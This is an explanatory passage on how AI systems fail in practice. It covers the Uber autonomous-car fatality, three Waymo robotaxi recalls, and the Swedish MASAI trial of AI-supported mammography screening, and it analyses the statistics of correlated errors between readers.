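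Planning was the last stage to fail. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm. By then, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake at full force just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

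The system had enough time to stop the car. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle. Braking within the system's limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A driver might well have been unsure at first whether the shape was a cyclist or a pedestrian, but would not normally forget how it had been moving each time they changed their mind. The actual operator made a more familiar human error by looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause.

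Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was assessing its own software on a case it already knew. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have corrected the category, but they would not have stopped the software from discarding her history when the category changed.

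### Three robotaxi recalls

A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may go. Waymo's recent recall filings describe failures that barely show up in its crash comparison, because nobody was hurt or because they happened on freeways. Companies write these filings themselves, and Waymo's include little technical detail about causes.

#### Flooded roads

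On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. This looks like a planning failure, since the car had detected the danger, although it may also have misjudged the depth. People make this mistake too, and water depth is hard to judge from the surface.

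The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a first step, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions make the service safer by removing difficult conditions from the miles it drives. Improving the system can also lower the crash rate, and a single figure for crashes per mile doesn't show how much each contributed.

#### Closed freeway lanes

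In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so perception failed at least in part.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, so the fault may lie partly or wholly in planning rather than perception. An attentive person might miss one sign, especially at night, but would be much less likely to drive between cones at speed.

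Seven similar mistakes in one day also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. If one person misreads a lane closure, the next six will probably get it right, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, much as image networks tended to share errors in the laboratory. Because such failures are not independent, a good record over many miles is less reassuring than the 3/n rule suggests. However, one software update can correct every car. Waymo updated all of its driverless vehicles within two weeks, after restricting their use of freeways.

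#### Stopped school buses

A fault in the software that Waymo used from August to November 2025 led its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no resulting collisions. According to the NTSB, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars could have failed to recognise the buses' signals, or recognised them and still driven on, and the recall's description doesn't establish which. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, sometimes deliberately, so the mistake itself isn't distinctive of machines.

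### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomised trial creates its human comparison group in advance, whereas Waymo had to find one afterwards. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other kind, commercial software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas.

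Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

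| Result | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with software, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with software. AusDoc's headline presents the 12% as an established reduction, but the evidence doesn't establish one.

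The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 80 more cancers with the software than without it (340 versus 260), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them might still help, but the trial's follow-up was too short to show it.

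#### When a second reader helps

As with a person and an image network, two readers of mammograms help each other most when they miss different cases. Suppose two readers separately examine the same mammograms from 100 women with cancer, and each misses 25 of the cancers. If their misses are independent, they will miss about six of the same cancers. If they miss the same 25, the second reader finds no additional cancers, and if their misses never overlap, together they find all 100.

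False alarms can also overlap or differ, and they matter more in screening because few women have cancer. Suppose seven of every 1,000 women have it, each reader misses a quarter of cancers and wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, and two readers' mistakes are independent. Screening with one reader misses about 1.75 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalling every woman whom either of two readers flags would reduce that to about 0.44, but would nearly double the number of healthy women recalled, from about 30 to 59. Recalling only the women whom both readers flag would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss about three cancers per 1,000.

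Radiologists often discuss disagreements instead, which can reduce false alarms without missing as many cancers. That works only if they can tell which reader is right. They may drop a correct suspicion if they trust the software too much, or ignore a correct warning if they trust it too little. Combining readers cannot find a cancer that leaves no visible trace on the mammogram. Such cancers are part of the Bayes error for reading that image, and finding them would take a different kind of scan or a later one.

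MASAI tested radiologists and software together, so its results don't show which cancers each would have missed alone. The radiologists in the software group saw the software's assessments, so their readings were not independent of it. Based on the risk score, only one radiologist instead of two read most examinations in that group. If the software gave a cancer a low score and that radiologist overlooked it, no second radiologist had a chance to find it. The interval cancer results suggest that such losses did not outweigh the gains overall, but they can't show how often the software and the radiologist missed the same cancer.
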